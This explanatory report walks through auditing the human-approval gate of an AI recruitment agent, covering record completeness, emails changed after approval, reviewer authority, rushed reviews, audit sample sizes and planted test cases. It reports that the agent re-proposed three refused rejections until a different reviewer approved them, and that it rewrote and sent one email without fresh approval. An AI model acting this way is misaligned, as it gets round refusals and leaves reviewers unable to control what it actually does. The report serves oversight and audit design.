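The auditor also confirms that no refused action has an execution record. Reviewers had refused to let the agent reject 59 applicants, but a search by applicant shows that three of them were rejected anyway. In each case, the agent proposed the rejection again a day or two later, and a different reviewer approved it. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. The minimum schema doesn't record which of these a reviewer meant, so the auditor has to ask the first reviewers.

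Racioppi (2026) plans to measure completeness in much the same way in a test of *Mandato*, a proxy between agents and their tools that checks each call against a signed authorisation and sends some calls to a person. The tool servers would accept connections only from the proxy, which would probably have blocked the developer's direct connection. In the test, the evaluators would restart the proxy and interrupt its decision service, then calculate the share of calls reaching the tools that had a log record. The target is 100%, and Racioppi would treat any gap as a defect. The employer fails that standard because of the 11 emails, whatever its coverage.

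Racioppi also plans to report the median time people take to confirm a call and how often they abandon a request. Mandato is still being built, and none of these measures has results.

### Fourteen emails that changed after approval

Reviewers released 1,901 emails, 39 of them after changes. For all 1,901, the auditor compares the hash of the email the reviewer released with the hash of the email the system sent. The hashes differ for 14 emails, so the auditor gets the approved text from the employer's store and the sent text from the email server's archive.

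- Eleven emails end with a legal notice that the email software began to add late on 31 March. When the auditor removes the notice and computes the hash again, it matches.
- Two went to a different address, because the applicants had updated their details after the approval.
- One has a different second paragraph. The server had rejected the first attempt, and the agent wrote the email again instead of resending it.

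The legal notice is harmless, but the employer should add it before the review. Otherwise every email in April will fail this check, and nobody will notice a real substitution among them. The two new addresses are probably fine too, but the auditor should confirm them in the applicants' accounts, because sending personal data to the wrong person would produce the same mismatch.

The gate failed when it let the rewritten email through without a new approval, even if the new paragraph is an improvement.

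### Who had the authority to decide

Each decision record includes the reviewer's role, but that role comes from the approval application, which may be out of date. The auditor therefore asks the keyholder to check each role against a dated staff register.

Six reviewers made the 1,960 decisions. Five were recruiters all month. The sixth, R-08, moved to payroll on 17 March but made 23 more decisions after that, because the application still listed R-08 as a recruiter. R-08 no longer had the authority to make those decisions, although a person did make them and they may all be right. Without them, coverage would be just under 97%.

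The auditor should also check when someone entered R-08's move in the register. A late or backdated entry could make an authorised decision look unauthorised, or the other way round.

### 310 decisions in an hour

On 24 March, R-05 decided 310 requests between four and five in the afternoon, an average of 11.6 seconds each (3,600 / 310). The opening times show that R-05 opened them one after another, so this wasn't a single bulk approval.

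For comparison, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also measured how long participants took with each of its four approval screens.

| What participants saw | Median decision time | Unsafe requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% |
| The description and the exact parameters | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% |
| The parameters, the user's instructions and a chronological log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% |
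| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequences | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% |

R-05 decided faster than the typical participant did with even the simplest screen, though the tasks were different. The table also shows why time is a poor measure of quality. In the first three rows, participants approved fewer unsafe requests as they took longer to decide, but they also had more information, which may explain the whole improvement. With the consequence-based screen, they decided faster than with the log and approved no more unsafe requests.

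A long review doesn't prove the reviewer paid attention either. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described approving actions without necessarily thinking about the content, and focusing only on whether the final result worked.

A short latency can rule out a specific claim, such as a claim by the employer that R-05 read all 310 CVs during that hour. If a CV takes two minutes to read, reading them all would have taken more than ten hours. But R-05 might have read the CVs that morning, or all 310 applicants might have lacked a required driving licence. The auditor should check the recruitment database's access log and ask the keyholder to arrange an interview.

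All 310 of R-05's decisions were approvals, which also needs explaining. Reviewers refused or changed 98 of the month's other 1,650 decisions, or 5.9%. At that rate, R-05 would have refused or changed about 18. The missing licences could explain this too.

The auditor should also ask why one person had 310 requests to decide. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) proposes, based on what software practitioners write about code review, that a higher load makes reviews shallower. This is opinion, not measurement, but it fits the decline in Anthropic's experiment. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such overload can exist unnoticed long before any specific failure gets through. A month without complaints from applicants is therefore weak evidence that the reviews were sound.

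If a regulator set a minimum latency, firms could meet it without reviewing any more carefully. The employer could disable the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds, and R-05 could wait without reading the request. The employer could also count latency from the creation of the request, so that time in the queue looks like review time. The auditor could detect the disabled button from a cluster of decisions just after 30 seconds, and the inflated latency from the times when reviewers opened the requests. It's safer to use latency to choose which decisions to examine more closely.

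Published review times for deployed agents are a weak benchmark. Nachuma and Zibran report a median time to decision of under one hour for pull requests from Codex, nine hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. These times run from submission to decision, so they include nights, weekends and other times when nobody was reading the code.

### How large a sample the auditor needs

Software can match hashes and message numbers for every email. Replaying a review takes much longer because someone has to rebuild the reviewer's screen and decide the case again, so the auditor needs a sample of reviews.

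The calculation is easiest to follow for missing records. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions lack a record. One action picked at random has a record with probability 0.99, and *n* actions all have one with probability 0.99<sup>n</sup>. The probability of finding at least one gap is whatever remains. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US food safety inspectorate, gives the general formula:

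p = 1 − (1 − v)<sup>n</sup>

Here *v* is the share of actions with the fault, *n* is the sample size and *p* is the probability of finding at least one fault. For p = 0.95 and v = 0.01:

0.99<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

The auditor has to round up, so the sample is 299.

The formula depends on three assumptions. The first is that the sample is random and comes from a complete list. An email without a record can't appear in a sample drawn from the log, so the auditor has to draw from the email server's list. Checking one whole week wouldn't be enough, because all 11 unrecorded emails went out in the same 18 minutes and could all fall outside that week.

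The second assumption is that every draw has the same chance of finding a fault. This is strictly true only if the auditor could draw the same email twice. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives an estimate for samples without repeats at 95% confidence, where *N* is the number of items and *b* the number of faulty ones:

n = N(1 − e<sup>−3/b</sup>)

For 100 faulty actions among 10,000, this gives 296, which is hardly different.

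The third assumption is that the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. Epidemiologists have the same problem when showing that a population is free from an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that certainty would require testing every individual with a perfect test.

The result is also easy to misread. If the auditor finds no gaps in a sample of 299 emails, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the month's emails lack a record, but dozens could still lack one. If the auditor finds one gap, that doesn't show that the rate is above 1%. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about positive tests for disease.

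A sample of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of including any of the 11 unrecorded emails. By Rivest's estimate, the auditor would need to check about 2,370 of the 9,919 emails for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 11, so it makes more sense to have software match all 9,919.

### Deciding the cases again

For the replay, the auditor draws 299 of the 1,960 decisions at random. By Rivest's estimate, a sample of 274 would be enough to test for a fault that affects 20 of the 1,960, so the auditor has 25 to spare. Eight of the sampled decisions can't be rebuilt because someone has overwritten the applicant's summary, which leaves 291.

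A recruiter from outside the company decides each case from the rebuilt screen, without knowing the original decision. She then reads the applicant's full CV and decides again. She disagrees with the original reviewer in 12 cases when she has only the screen, and in 17 more after reading the CVs.

Nine of the first 12 disagreements come from R-05's busy hour, which supplied only 46 of the 291 cases. This is much better evidence of careless review than the 11.6 seconds, because the second recruiter had the same information on the screen. It still doesn't prove that R-05 was wrong nine times. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who judged whether 125 agent actions were risky agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

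The other 17 cases point to a fault in the approval screen. The second recruiter agreed with the original decision until she read the CV, so the summary had probably left out something important, and a more careful reviewer would likely have made the same mistake. Seventeen of 291 is 5.8%. At that rate, about 115 decisions over the month would be affected, or between 60 and 170 allowing for sampling error. Retraining R-05 wouldn't help those applicants, but adding the CV to the approval screen might.

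The employer could also test its reviewers with planted cases, as Anthropic's vendor did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends using materially wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. It also lists latency, rejection and edit rates, and the quality of sampled reviews as evidence for human approval. If reviewers approve the planted proposals as a formality, the agent is working with less supervision than the firm claims in its policy.

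For the recruitment agent, a planted case could be the rejection of a fictional applicant who clearly meets every requirement. The keyholder would need to keep a list of the planted cases hidden from the reviewers. The auditor would need the list too, because a planted email that was approved but never reached the email server would otherwise look like a fault in the log.
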